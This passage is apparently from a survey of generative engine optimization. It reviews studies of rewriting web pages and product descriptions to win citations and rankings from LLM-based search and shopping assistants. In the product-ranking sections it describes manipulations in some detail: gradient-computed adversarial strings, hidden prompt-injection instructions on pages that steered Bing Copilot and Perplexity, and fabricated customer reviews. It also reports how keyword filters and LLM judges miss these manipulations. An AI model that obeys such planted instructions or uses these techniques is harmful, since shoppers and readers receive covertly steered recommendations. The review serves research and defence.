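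ChatGPT was also more likely to cite pages that it retrieved in many runs. In a random pair of one cited and one uncited page, the cited page was retrieved in more runs about 65% of the time. This fits the view that publishers should work on retrieval first, although Jiang and colleagues only observed ChatGPT and did not change any pages. They advise testing GEO methods again whenever the model changes, since even closely related versions search differently. GPT-5.2 Instant ran several searches every time, while GPT-5.3 Instant did so in only 6% of runs.

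### Does GEO help small publishers?

Aggarwal and colleagues argued that GEO could "democratize the digital space". Large companies have the links and well-known domains that help them rank in Google, but a language model works from the text, so a small business with a well-written page should be able to compete. Their evidence is the fifth-ranked page that gained 115% even when its rivals used the same method. In Wu and colleagues' set of research questions, AutoGEO similarly raised the average share of the least visible pages from 9.5% to 35.8%. Some of that rise may have happened anyway, because a page picked for a bad result often does better the next time.

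The objection that GEO only redistributes attention is true by definition within a single answer, because the pages' shares add up to 100%. When the weakest of five pages rises from 9.5% to 35.8%, the average share of the other four falls from 22.6% to 16.0%. But this doesn't contradict the claim about small publishers, since they can benefit from redistribution. C-SEO Bench doesn't contradict it either, because an average gain of zero can consist of gains for weak pages and losses for strong ones.

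A bigger problem is that the studies measured a page's position or visibility, not the size of its publisher. Fifth place on Google is a very good position, and a page there may well belong to a large company. Most small publishers' pages are too far down for the model to receive them. To find out whether small publishers benefit, researchers would have to record who owns each page and include pages that start outside the results.

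Rewriting a page can't help a start-up if the search never finds the page, and the limited evidence on small firms is discouraging. Martinez summarises a study by Sharma of 112 start-ups, in which ChatGPT recognised 99.4% of their products when asked about them by name but mentioned them only 3.3% of the time when asked for that kind of product. The figures for Perplexity were 94.3% and 8.3%.

Publishers that don't write in English may face a further barrier. When Jiang and colleagues asked questions in Chinese, GPT-5.5 Instant searched only in English in 69.6% of runs. A small Chinese-language publisher could follow every rule in AutoGEO's list and still have little chance of being cited in those runs.

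The experiments show little sign that GEO benefits readers by leading publishers to add useful information. On Wu and colleagues' research questions, AutoGEO more than doubled the rewritten page's share of Gemini's answers, from 20.2% to 43.8%, but the proportion of key points that the answers covered rose only from 40.3% to 42.4%.

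## Product descriptions written to win AI recommendations

When a shopper asks an AI assistant for a coffee machine, a language model may read ten sellers' descriptions and rank the products. Each seller controls only its own description. Rewriting it in ways similar to those that earn a page more citations can move the product up the list, as can cruder tricks such as hidden instructions to the model. The shopper may buy the first product named without opening any page, so a seller has a lot at stake in the ranking.

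### Three ways to write for the model

A seller with a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, can compute text that makes the model more likely to name their product first. A program adds a string of tokens to the product description, calculates which token replacements are likely to help, tries some of them and keeps the best. It repeats this hundreds or thousands of times, and the resulting string often looks like gibberish. Sellers can only do this calculation on models with published weights, although a string computed for one model sometimes works on another.

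Other methods need only the ranking model's answers. A writing model drafts several sales pitches, the ranking model ranks the product with each pitch attached, and the writing model revises the most successful ones. The simplest approach has a chatbot rewrite the description once in a more persuasive style, without testing the result on any ranking model.

*Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility* (Kumar and Lakkaraju, 2024) was an early demonstration of computed strings. The researchers gave Meta's Llama 2 a catalogue of ten invented coffee machines and asked for an affordable one. A $199 machine almost never appeared in the answers, but after 100 rounds of replacements in its string, it came first, ahead of a $59 machine. When the researchers shuffled the order of the catalogue, however, the string improved the machine's rank in only about 40% of trials. A string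 for an $89 machine lowered that machine's rank about as often as it raised it. Strings computed on shuffled catalogues worked much better when the order changed.

In *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines* (2024), Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues collected manufacturers' pages for eight real products in each of 50 categories. They tried to promote the product that the model usually ranked lowest, and improved their text by querying the model. With OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, these products rose by five places on average. The researchers then put altered pages online and gave the URLs to a Perplexity model that could read the web. Products rose by almost three places there, even though the researchers had tuned the text on GPT-4 Turbo.

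*Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2024) tested live search products. The researchers published pages for invented cameras and asked Microsoft's Bing Copilot to choose between these and real cameras from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm. Bing recommended an invented camera in 34.0% of answers when its page had no hidden instruction and in 59.4% when it had one. The figure for the real cameras was 57.9%.

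In a test with two invented cameras, Bing became 2.5 times as likely to recommend the manipulated one as its rival. Bing had recommended both every time before the manipulation, so the difference arose entirely because it now recommended the rival less often. A hidden instruction on an unrelated page could also make Bing cite one news outlet and leave out the others. This worked at most 25% of the time, but when it did, 80% of the answers did not mention the page with the instruction, so a reader would have had little chance of tracing the manipulation.

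The researchers named their own website in most of their questions to make sure Bing would find the pages. Real shoppers don't do this, and Bing has changed since 2024.

### Fifteen methods under the same conditions

These teams used different products, prompts and measures, so their results don't show which method works best. *GEO-BENCH* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 methods under the same conditions. Three methods compute strings from the ranker's weights. Two have a language model add a sales pitch, one in a single attempt and the other through a tree search that keeps the best pitches and develops them further. The other ten are rewriting styles from earlier GEO research, including the two that Puerto and colleagues introduced in *C-SEO Bench*.

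The test uses 83 lists of seven to ten items, mostly products. Every item takes a turn as the one to promote, which gives 729 targets. Language models tend to favour certain positions in a list, so the researchers had the ranker read each list in ten random orders and took the target's median rank. They then calculated its normalised rank gain:

gain = (rank before − rank after) / (number of items − 1)

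A product that rises from seventh to fourth in a list of ten gains (7 − 4) / (10 − 1) = 3/9, or about 0.33. Rising from last to first gives 1, and a fall gives a negative number.

The main ranker was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with published weights. The researchers also used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 14B, Mistral 7B and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The table converts the gain on Llama into places in a list of ten.

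| Method | Gain on Llama | Places in a list of ten | Products moved to first place | Gain on GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search for a sales pitch | 0.179 | 1.6 | 24% | 0.096 |
| All rewriting styles combined | 0.125 | 1.1 | 22% | 0.082 |
| Added quotations | 0.105 | 0.9 | 15% | 0.071 |
| Added references | 0.098 | 0.9 | 12% | 0.070 |
| Added statistics | 0.090 | 0.8 | 10% | 0.048 |
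| Authoritative tone | 0.083 | 0.7 | 9% | 0.048 |
| Summary for a language model | 0.079 | 0.7 | 15% | 0.079 |
| Sales pitch, single attempt | 0.053 | 0.5 | 7% | 0.053 |
| StealthRank (computed string) | 0.031 | 0.3 | 10% | 0.034 |
| RAF (computed string) | 0.026 | 0.2 | 6% | 0.013 |
| STS (computed string, 30 targets only) | 0.013 | 0.1 | 0% | −0.002 |

The other four styles (greater fluency, simpler language, technical terms and unusual words) gained at most 0.02 on Llama. Tree search had the highest average, but its lead over the combined rewrite was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. A seller can therefore get much of the benefit from one request to a chatbot.

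The computed strings did worst, although the programs that produced them had used the weights of the same model that then ranked the products. Nimase and colleagues attribute this to the prompt, the instructions that the ranker receives along with the descriptions. Someone with a copy of the weights still doesn't know what prompt a shop or search provider uses, so each program computed its strings using a prompt of its own. The strings lost most of their effect under a different prompt, whereas a persuasive description makes sense under any prompt.

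This comparison somewhat favors tree search, which tested its pitches under the real prompt. Nimase and colleagues acknowledge that a string computed with the real prompt might do better, but they did not test one. Their result shows only that the weights are of little use to a seller who doesn't know the prompt.

Most of tree search's advantage over the single attempt comes from the ranker's feedback. Tree search gained more than three times as much with the same writing model, and a larger writing model did not change its average gain. The search needed about 74 rankings per product, so a seller would probably have to run it on a substitute model instead of a live assistant. Pitches developed on Llama gained 0.160 on Qwen, 0.187 on Mistral and 0.096 on GPT-4o-mini. However, all four rankers had the same prompt, so a seller who has to guess the prompt might gain less.

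The averages also depend on how the researchers weight their five collections of lists. RAF gained 0.18 on the largest collection but almost nothing on the others. Counting every target equally raises its average from 0.026 to 0.097, ahead of the single sales pitch. All four rankers are fairly small models from 2024, so the results may not carry over to the much stronger models in current assistants.

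As with pages rewritten for citations, a change that helps a seller at one stage of a search can hurt it at another. Nimase and colleagues ran the same texts through a cross-encoder, a re-ranking model that scores each description separately against the query. Adding quotations helped with every language model but lowered a product's rank with the cross-encoder (a gain of −0.103). The summary for a language model, which restates the product type, did best with the cross-encoder, with a gain of 0.288.

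### The same text, five times the gain

StealthRank's published code computes the strings and measures how well they work. Nimase and colleagues retested strings from this code with the same ranking model but under their own conditions. The average gain fell from 0.25 to 0.05, and on one collection from 0.43 to 0.03.

The released program formatted its prompts for Llama 2, although it was testing the newer Llama 3.1. It also laid out the product list and worded the shopper's request differently, and it did not take the median over ten orders. Nimase and colleagues changed all of this at once, so they can't tell which difference mattered most. Success rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

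*Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest recent figure. Its system, CORE, moved products to first place in 80.3% of trials on average with its best strategy. The researchers tested it on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok 3, using lists of ten products from Amazon's search results in 15 categories.

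CORE has a language model write an argument for ranking a target product first, then adds the argument to the product's description. If the ranking model's order is then too far from the desired one, CORE revises the argument and tries again. In one version, the argument is written as a review by a customer who bought the product and compared it with alternatives. No such customer exists, so this version fails Martinez's requirement that evidence be authentic. The review's wording is nearly as natural as an ordinary description's, which makes it hard to catch with a perplexity test.

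Martinez objects that CORE gives the ranker a fixed list of ten products with the target always in last place. Products in that position never reached first place without help, because the models largely kept the order they received. Kumar and Lakkaraju's strings lost much of their advantage when they shuffled the catalogue, which shows why a fixed order matters. CORE's arguments are ordinary prose and may be less sensitive to order, but finding out would require a test with shuffled lists. Like most GEO experiments, CORE's also starts after the search, as Martinez points out, so it can't help a product outside Amazon's top ten.

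### What filters catch

A shop or search provider could screen descriptions before the ranker reads them. Nimase and colleagues tested three kinds of screening:

- The keyword filter looks for 78 promotional words and phrases, such as "best" and "top choice". It flagged 6% of the original, unedited descriptions.
- The perplexity test looks for very unpredictable text, such as most computed strings.
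- The judge is another language model, Qwen2.5 14B. It estimates how likely a description is to contain material meant to influence a ranking system instead of informing a buyer. The researchers set its threshold so that it also flagged 6% of the originals.

The researchers compared each edited text's perplexity with that of its original rather than setting a 6% threshold. StealthRank's strings raised the perplexity of descriptions to 4.3 times the original level and STS's raised it to nine times, so a perplexity test would probably catch most of them. It would miss the most effective methods, because the sales pitches and successful rewrites were on average more predictable than the originals.

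The next table shows how often the other two filters flagged an edited description and how much gain was left. Nimase and colleagues assumed that the shop would replace every flagged description with the original, which removes the gain from the edit.

| Method | Flagged by keywords | Flagged by judge | Gain with no filter | Left after keywords | Left after judge | Left after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
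| Tree search, Llama as writer | 44% | 60% | 0.179 | 0.098 | 0.074 | 0.054 |
| Tree search, Qwen as writer | 43% | 22% | 0.177 | 0.095 | 0.136 | 0.081 |
| All rewriting styles combined | 74% | 31% | 0.125 | 0.015 | 0.108 | 0.015 |
| Added quotations | 40% | 76% | 0.105 | 0.042 | 0.020 | 0.007 |
| Added statistics | 19% | 74% | 0.090 | 0.071 | 0.021 | 0.022 |
| Authoritative tone | 31% | 10% | 0.083 | 0.047 | 0.078 | 0.043 |
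| StealthRank | 54% | 100% | 0.031 | −0.005 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The two filters catch different kinds of rewrites. Statistics rarely contain a listed word but often look suspicious to the judge, while the combined rewrite contains many listed words but often gets past the judge. Most methods gain little when both filters are used, but the researchers let the pair wrongly flag 10% of honest descriptions. Even then, tree search with Qwen as the writer keeps nearly half its gain.

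The judge looks much better on a different measure, scoring a random tree-search description (with Llama as the writer) as more suspicious than a random original 95% of the time. But a shop needs a fixed threshold, and one that clears 94% of honest sellers also clears 40% of those manipulated descriptions. The judge was particularly bad at catching successful rewrites, missing more than 90% of the products that reached first place through the combined rewrite, the authoritative tone or the summary.

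As with spam detection, false alarms can outnumber correct detections when most sellers are honest. If 50 of 1,000 sellers use the combined rewrite, the judge flags about 16 of them and 57 of the 950 honest ones, so nearly four in five flagged sellers are honest. The false alarm rate also varies between catalogues. When the researchers set the judge's threshold on four catalogues to flag 5% of honest descriptions, it flagged 43% of honest descriptions in the fifth.

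These results may overstate how well filters would work in practice, because none of the methods was designed to fool the judge. A seller could run each draft through a similar judge and discard the ones it flagged. If the shop only restores the original text, as assumed here, a seller who gets caught also loses nothing by trying.

### When every seller does it

A seller's best text may depend on what its rivals have written. *Exploring LLM biases to manipulate AI search overview* (Smirnov, 2026) trained a small language model to rewrite search snippets so that another model would choose them for an AI answer. The training failed when the model saw only the snippet it had to rewrite, and succeeded when it could also read the competing ones. Smirnov concludes that rankers compare snippets with each other rather than against a fixed standard. This is plausible, but Smirnov also changed other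 parts of the training between the two attempts, so access to the competing snippets may not be the only reason for the success.

Nestaas and colleagues examined what happens when several sellers manipulate the same ranker. They asked Bing and Perplexity to recommend one of four products and varied how many of the product pages contained an attack. A seller did better by attacking, no matter how many rivals already were. But when all of them attacked, each got fewer recommendations than when none did. When Perplexity used Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, it often refused to recommend anything if several pages contained attacks.

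Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The study shows its results only as graphs, so the numbers below are invented to illustrate the pattern. They give the sales of two camera sellers, A and B, for every 100 shoppers.

| | B is honest | B manipulates |
|---|---|---|
| A is honest | A sells 40, B sells 40 | A sells 10, B sells 60 |
| A manipulates | A sells 60, B sells 10 | A sells 25, B sells 25 |

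Manipulating raises A's sales from 40 cameras to 60 if B is honest, and from 10 to 25 if B also manipulates. B has the same choice, so both manipulate and sell 25 each, although each would have sold 40 if both had stayed honest. C-SEO Bench found a milder version of this with ordinary rewriting, where the average gain shrank as more competitors used the same method.

Honesty can pay if the sellers meet repeatedly. Suppose that they compete every month, and that each stays honest until the other manipulates, then manipulates forever. Let *d* be the value of a sale next month compared with one now. Staying honest is worth 40 / (1 − *d*) in total, and manipulating is worth 60 + 25*d* / (1 − *d*). Honesty is at least as good when

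*d* ≥ (60 − 40) / (60 − 25) ≈ 0.57

An established camera brand would easily meet this condition, but a seller who plans to abandon its brand name in a few weeks would not. The threat of retaliation also works only if sellers notice each other's manipulation, which is difficult when the text is hidden or there are hundreds of competitors.

*Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (2025) analyses a more detailed version of this repeated game, in which attacks cost money and sometimes fail. It finds that capping the success rate of attacks does little to reduce the incentive to manipulate. This may be partly because a defence can reduce the temptation and the deterrent by the same proportion. In the example, if a defence halves both the 20 sales a seller gains by manipulating alone and the 15 it loses when both manipulate, the condition becomes *d* ≥ 10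 / (10 + 7.5), which is still about 0.57.

A penalty greater than the value of 20 sales would make honesty the better choice for a seller, whatever the rival did. But the search provider would have to catch manipulators reliably, and a judge that mostly flags innocent sellers is a poor basis for heavy penalties.

It is also unclear which descriptions deserve a penalty. Nestaas and colleagues found that a model was more likely to follow promotional text that closely matched the shopper's request, but ordinary SEO encourages publishers to use their customers' words too. A phone shop that calls its products "the best and cheapest" may be exaggerating, but a search provider would have to check prices and quality to know.

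### Advertising that looks like advice

Shoppers can recognise a product page as advertising because it carries the seller's name, but its claims look like independent advice once a language model has turned them into a recommendation. *Position*, an anonymous paper on the risks of GEO submitted to a 2026 conference, cites a Salesforce survey of 8,350 shoppers in 21 countries, 39% of whom used AI for product discovery or similar shopping tasks. It argues that GEO rewards firms for hiding their commercial motives, because covert promotion can outperform open advertising.

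Advertising law deals most clearly with paid placement. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requires clear labels on paid advertisements so people can tell them from neutral information. A seller who rewrites its own product description has not paid for a place in an AI assistant's answer, and the assistant's operator may not know that the seller wrote the description for a language model. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has a similar gap. It bans search results that fail to disclose payments to the search provider for a higher ranking, but this ban doesn't cover money a seller spends on better copy.

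The law applies more clearly to false claims than to hidden instructions. A false claim about a camera can be deceptive advertising whether a person or a language model reads it first. Since October 2024, an FTC rule has also banned reviews by customers who don't exist, including AI-generated reviews. A seller who published CORE's invented reviews would probably break that rule. Hidden instructions make no claim that a shopper could read, although the recommendation they produce may still mislead.

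One-sided but accurate descriptions are the hardest case. Laws against false claims don't cover them, and *Position* points out that technical defences won't solve the problem either, because they mostly target false or malicious text. It proposes that policymakers extend FTC-style disclosure rules to AI answers. Operators would label an answer when its sources show clear signs of a commercial interest, such as a sponsorship tag or an affiliate link. In response to the objection that labels can be wrong and can make people distrust accurate advice, the paper says operators should use only unambiguous signs, test the labels on users and explain that a commercial interest doesn't make a claim false.

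Unambiguous signs, such as affiliate links and sponsorship tags, mostly identify publishers who are open about their interests. An answer based on HouseFresh's air purifier tests would get a label because the site has affiliate links, but an answer based on a manufacturer's fake customer review would not, because the review has no affiliate link or sponsorship tag.

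## Simulated ranking contests between automated publishers

The camera sellers in the prisoner's dilemma mainly choose whether to manipulate at all. Most publishers face a longer contest, in which they revise a page, see where it ranks and revise it again while their rivals do the same.

Kurland and Tennenholtz (2022), in *Competitive Search*, describe this contest as a game in which the publishers are the players, the pages they write are their moves, and the ranker determines each publisher's reward for every combination of moves. They leave out spam and consider only revisions that search providers accept, so any harm to users in their model comes from publishers who follow the rules.

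Search providers traditionally aim to put the page most likely to be relevant first, an approach called the probability ranking principle. For a fixed set of pages, this order is best under mild conditions. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting* (Ben Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2017) proved that it can stop being best once publishers respond to the rankings.

### Two publishers and two topics

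Suppose that 100 people search for lawn advice, 60 of them about weeds and 40 about moss. Publisher A can write a page that helps everyone who asks about weeds, or one that helps 90% of those who ask about moss. Publisher B's page would help 90% of readers with weeds but only 20% of readers with moss. Each publisher picks one topic. Readers open only the top result, and a publisher earns $1 for each reader it helps. If the ranker always puts the better page first, the publishers earn the following amounts:

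| Strict relevance ranking | B writes about weeds | B writes about moss |
|---|---|---|
| A writes about weeds | A earns $60, B earns $0 | A earns $60, B earns $8 |
| A writes about moss | A earns $36, B earns $54 | A earns $36, B earns $0 |

Publisher A earns more by writing about weeds, whatever publisher B does. B can't beat A on weeds, so it writes a poor page about moss. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing only its own move. These choices help 68 readers, but 90 would get help if the publishers swapped topics. The price of anarchy is the ratio of the best possible total to the total in the worst equilibrium, which here is 90/68, or about 1.3.

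Now suppose that the ranker tosses a coin whenever both pages cover the same topic:

| Coin toss between rivals | B writes about weeds | B writes about moss |
|---|---|---|
| A writes about weeds | A earns $30, B earns $27 | A earns $60, B earns $8 |
| A writes about moss | A earns $36, B earns $54 | A earns $18, B earns $4 |

B now earns more by writing about weeds whatever A does, so A does best by writing about moss. All 90 readers then get help. The coin toss doesn't hurt readers here because the publishers choose different topics. If there were more publishers than topics, some would have to share a topic, and the coin toss would send that topic's readers to the weaker page half the time.

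Ben Basat and colleagues found that randomness helps only in some cases. Strict relevance ranking remains optimal if every page covers a single topic and every publisher writes equally well about every topic. It can fail when publishers differ in skill, as in the example, or when pages cover several topics. A page might combine common advice on weeds with a unique section on a rare moss. If it ranks low for weeds, its publisher may delete the moss section to make the page look more relevant, and readers with the rare moss lose their only source.

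### When a contest settles

Some contests never reach an equilibrium. Suppose that two publishers compete for three queries, each publisher has one page, and there are three possible versions of it, which the ranker orders differently for each query:

| Query | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawn weeds | Version X | Version Y | Version Z |
| Lawn moss | Version Y | Version Z | Version X |
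| Bare patches | Version Z | Version X | Version Y |

Two publishers compete on three queries, and each can publish version X, Y or Z of a page. X outranks Y on two of the queries, Y outranks Z on two, and Z outranks X on two. Whichever version one publisher has, the other can win two queries by switching to the version that beats it, which gives the first publisher a reason to switch too. Nachimovsky, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024) proved that contests over several queries need not have an equilibrium, unlike contests over one. An equilibrium does exist if the publishers choose versions at random, but then the pages may never stop changing.

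A ranker can make contests calmer by giving near-misses some of the traffic. One option, called softmax, puts page *i* first with probability

e^(β × sᵢ) ÷ Σ e^(β × sⱼ)

where s is a page's relevance score and the sum covers all competing pages. Take two pages with scores of 0.9 and 0.8. If β is 1, the better page comes first 52% of the time. If β is 10, it does so 73% of the time, and if β is 100, almost always. *The Search for Stability* (2023) reports that large values of β bring back the instability of strict relevance ranking, but that a middle range made nearly all simulated contests settle. For some values, users were also better off than under strict ranking. The same paper proves that an equilibrium always exists if a page's share of the traffic rises in a straight line with its relevance compared with its rivals'.

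When publishers all write the same thing, search providers can also try diversifying results, so that the second-ranked page offers something the first lacks. In *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification*, Reinman, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026) analysed two common diversification methods for queries with several aspects, such as the price and colour of a phone. They found a trade-off between variety and stability.

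One method, xQuAD, gives a page credit for covering aspects that the pages above it have neglected. If readers' interests are spread symmetrically around an average, every publisher's best move is to write the same average page, whatever the others do. An average page covers opposite interests equally well, so it leaves them equally neglected, and the best addition is another average page. If interests are lopsided, there may be no equilibrium. The paper gives an example with three publishers in which 75% of the interest is in one aspect and 25% in another.

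The other method, xMMR, rewards a page for differing from those above it. With two publishers, an equilibrium always exists, and their pages differ. With three, an equilibrium may not exist, so the provider can get variety but also constant rewriting.

Reinman and colleagues propose a remedy in which the ranker scores each page by how much it would benefit the reader, given the pages ranked above it. An equilibrium then always exists. The first publisher writes the best page, the second writes the best page given the first, and so on, and none can gain by changing their page. When the benefit depends on novelty, the pages also differ. The proof assumes that publishers know how the ranker works and that their rewards match the benefit to readers, which may not be true of publishers paid by the click.

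### What human writers learned

Publishers usually have to guess how a ranker works. *Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory* (Raifer, Raiber and colleagues, 2017) studied this guesswork in the earliest controlled contests between human writers. Five or six students competed for the top ranking on each of 31 queries. After each round, they saw how a hidden ranker had ordered everyone's pages and could revise their own.

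The students learned to imitate the winners, which is sensible because past rankings are the only evidence of what the ranker favors. In the theoretical version of the contest, copying past winners limits a publisher's worst-case regret, which is the most by which it could have done better by writing something else.

Imitation can also spread a winning page's faults. Kurland and Tennenholtz warn that a highly ranked page containing false news could influence what other publishers write. *Driving the Herd* (2021) found in tests that a search engine could push contestants towards chosen topics by biasing its ranker or exploiting their tendency to follow one another. The paper treats deliberate steering by search engines as a smaller concern than publishers using the engines to steer others.

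### Language models join the contest

Researchers entered programs in these contests before chatbots became common. *Ranking-Incentivized Quality Preserving Content Modification* (2020) describes a program that competed against students by replacing one sentence at a time, and predicts that authors without such tools won't be able to compete.

In *White Hat Search Engine Optimization using Large Language Models*, Bardas, Mordo and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o. They gave it a query, a page and some past rankings, and asked for a revision that stayed very close to the original. They tested 192 versions of the prompt on records of old student contests and selected two. One includes pairs of pages and identifies which ranked higher, and the other includes whole rankings.

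They then entered these two agents in new contests on 15 queries against students who didn't know they were competing with a machine. The table gives averages over three rounds. Promotion is the change in a page's rank divided by the largest change possible.

| Contestant | Promotion | Pages of good quality | Relevant pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent shown pairs | 0.098 | 82% | 80% |
| Students in the same contests | 0.029 | 93% | 64% |
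| Agent shown whole rankings | 0.050 | 91% | 80% |
| Students in the same contests | −0.013 | 73% | 66% |

The agents climbed faster, but an average of 0.098 is less than half a place in a contest with five pages. The paper does not mark either lead in promotion as statistically significant. On the old records, the same agents had scored between 0.24 and 0.35. Those scores are probably inflated, because the researchers had used the same records to choose the prompts, and the students in them could not respond to the agents' pages.

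Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues (2025), in *CSP*, ran contests without students. In their simulator, which later papers call LEMSS, language models compete to rank for a query over 30 rounds. The researchers used small models, with up to about nine billion parameters, and compared the results with those of a seven-round student contest that used the same ranker.

Like the students, the models imitated winners. Their pages were more alike than the students' pages, though few were outright copies at first. After seven rounds, four-player contests had an average of 3.8 different pages with students and 3.6 or 3.75 with Meta's Llama. Google's Gemma copied more, and its five-player contests ended with about 2.5 different pages on average. Some of this similarity comes from the design, because all the players in a contest were the same model and differed only in an assigned persona, such as an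 English teacher or a professional editor.

Imitation did not clearly harm readers. On average, 2.3 to 2.7 of the three human judges accepted a model's winning page as valid content, compared with about 2.1 for a student's. The students' winning pages were slightly more relevant, however. When the researchers told the models not to copy, the winning pages were lower in quality and relevance in most rounds.

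Mordo and colleagues also report that one player often dominated the human contests, while wins were more evenly shared among the models. The best student in each contest won 2.62 times an equal share of the rounds, compared with 1.4 times for the best model. Much of this gap could come from the student contests being shorter. If four equally good players win at random, the luckiest will average about 1.8 times an equal share over the students' seven rounds and 1.4 times over the models' 30. The models' result therefore matches chance, while the students' result is still above it.

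### Training an agent on rankings

A prompted model sees past rankings but doesn't learn from them permanently. Mordo, Dekel and colleagues (2025), in *RLRF*, trained models to win. The name stands for reinforcement learning from ranker feedback, and the method turns rankings into training data in four steps:

1. Five copies of a model compete for a query in the simulator, starting from the same page.
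2. After a few rounds, the researchers save the prompt that the model received, along with the pages that ranked first and last.
3. They repeat this for 450 queries, with one pair of pages from each.
4. They adjust the model so that it becomes more likely to write the winning page of each pair and less likely to write the losing one.

The last step uses a weighted version of a method called direct preference optimisation. In its basic form, training lowers this quantity for each pair:

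loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(w) / π₀(w)) − log(π(l) / π₀(l))])

Here π(w) and π(l) are the probabilities that the model being trained gives to the winning and losing pages, and π₀ denotes the original model's probabilities. The function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β, which the researchers set to 0.1, controls how strongly the loss responds to changes in these probabilities. Before training, the two models are identical and the loss is 0.69. If the winning page becomes ten times as likely and the losing page a tenth as likely, the loss falls to 0.49. The calculation doesn't use the ranker's internal scores, so a publisher who can see only the order of results could use the same method.

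For comparison, the researchers built a static training set. A model wrote one page for each query and revised it five times without any rivals. The ranker then picked the best and worst revisions.

Each trained agent competed against four untrained agents on 50 new queries, over 30 rounds. In some contests the opponents ran on the same model as the trained agent, and in others on a mix of models. With five players, an agent would win 20% of rounds by chance.

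| Model and training data | Prompt shows | Wins against mixed models | Best opponent | Wins against the same model | Best opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, static | Pairs | 29% | 21% | 29% | 20% |
| Mistral, static | Rankings | 29% | 20% | 58% | 17% |
| Mistral, contests | Pairs | 36% | 20% | 71% | 13% |
| Mistral, contests | Rankings | 60% | 11% | 75% | 10% |
| Gemma, contests | Rankings | 34% | 19% | 54% | 15% |
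| Llama, contests | Rankings | 24% | 24% | 59% | 14% |
| Qwen, contests | Rankings | 33% | 18% | 49% | 16% |

Training on contests worked better than static training, so an agent seems to benefit from learning how rivals behave as well as what ranks well. The 60% for Mistral is impressive because it was the weakest of the four models before training. But it is the best result from the most thoroughly tested model, and Llama gained no advantage over mixed opponents. The wins against identical models look more lopsided than they are because four equal opponents split the remaining rounds. In one-on-one contests, the trained Mistral won 72% to 74% of rounds.

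A larger model may do as well without training. In a one-round test on old student contests, the trained Mistral, with eight billion parameters, had a promotion score of 0.27. An untrained Gemma with 27 billion parameters scored 0.30 and stayed much closer to the original page, with a faithfulness score of 0.94 compared with Mistral's 0.41. However, an even larger untrained model, Qwen with 32 billion parameters, fell in the rankings.

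A trained agent's advantage also depends on having few trained rivals, since five equally good agents can't each win 60% of the rounds. Similarly, the gains from rewriting pages for AI answers shrink when competitors adopt the same method. When several trained agents competed, their pages also became more alike.

### Twenty rounds of rewriting

In *CHASE*, Gao, Su and colleagues (2026) studied how a whole collection of pages changes when publishers keep adapting to one ranker. They used pages from six domains in C-SEO Bench, with 20 queries per domain and five to ten pages per query. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranked the pages, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini rewrote them and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 judged their quality. Using a different company's model for each task reduces the risk that the judge rates pages higher for matching its own style.

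In each round, the ranker orders the pages for a query five times, with the input shuffled, and the researchers average the results. They measure 25 features of every page, such as its length, its number of headings and how often it cites sources. A statistical model then picks the five features that best separate the top 10% of pages from the rest. The top pages' average values for these features form a target profile. Each of the other pages has about a 29% chance of being rewritten towards that profile, while the top pages stay unchanged. The researchers run the whole simulation five times.

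The pages move towards the profile because the rewriter has instructions to move them there. Gao and colleagues measure whether pages closer to the profile are also better, using Spearman's ρ, a correlation between two rankings that runs from −1 to 1. Quality is the judge's average score for accuracy, completeness and usefulness, on a scale from 1 to 5. Similarity compares pages for the same query, and a value of 1 would mean that their embeddings point in the same direction.

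| Domain | ρ, start → end | Quality, start → end | Similarity, start → end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 0.110 → 0.063 | 3.51 → 3.62 | 0.731 → 0.720 |
| Video games | 0.129 → 0.062 | 2.27 → 2.23 | 0.334 → 0.348 |
| Books | 0.022 → 0.004 | 3.02 → 2.84 | 0.406 → 0.419 |
| Web questions | 0.202 → 0.095 | 2.91 → 2.83 | 0.513 → 0.517 |
| News | 0.164 → 0.060 | 2.20 → 2.19 | 0.517 → 0.524 |
| Debate | 0.104 → 0.039 | 3.03 → 3.03 | 0.626 → 0.628 |

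The link between the winning profile and quality weakened in every domain, by 0.068 on average. A plausible reason is that a feature stops being a sign of quality once anyone can add it. If careful writers happen to use more headings, headings help identify good pages until everyone else adds them too.

But the link was weak from the start, and the pages barely got worse. Average quality rose in retail, fell by 0.18 points for books and changed by less than 0.1 elsewhere. Diversity hardly changed either. The clearest loss for readers was on web questions, where AI answers written from the final pages covered about 15 percentage points less of a checklist of important points.

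To check whether any repeated rewriting would have the same effect, the researchers replaced the winning profile with random targets in three domains. The link changed less in all three:

| Domain | Change in ρ with the winning profile | Change in ρ with random targets |
|---|---|---|
| Retail | −0.047 | +0.001 |
| Debate | −0.065 | +0.014 |
| News | −0.104 | −0.036 |

This supports the view that optimizing for the ranker causes the decline, but the random control runs differed from the main runs in other ways. In debate, for example, ρ started at 0.104 in the main runs and 0.009 in the control. The control also had three runs per domain instead of five.

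The size of the decline depends on when it is measured. In news, ρ was 0.191 after 15 rounds, higher than at the start, but fell to 0.060 after 20. If the simulation had stopped at round 15, the average decline would have been 0.050, and news would have been the only one of the six domains with an increase.

Gao and colleagues used rank as a stand-in for visibility in AI answers. When they had the ranker write answers with citations, a randomly chosen cited page outranked a randomly chosen uncited one 85% of the time. This supports using rank as a stand-in, but the same model produced both the rankings and the answers, and another company's assistant might cite different pages.

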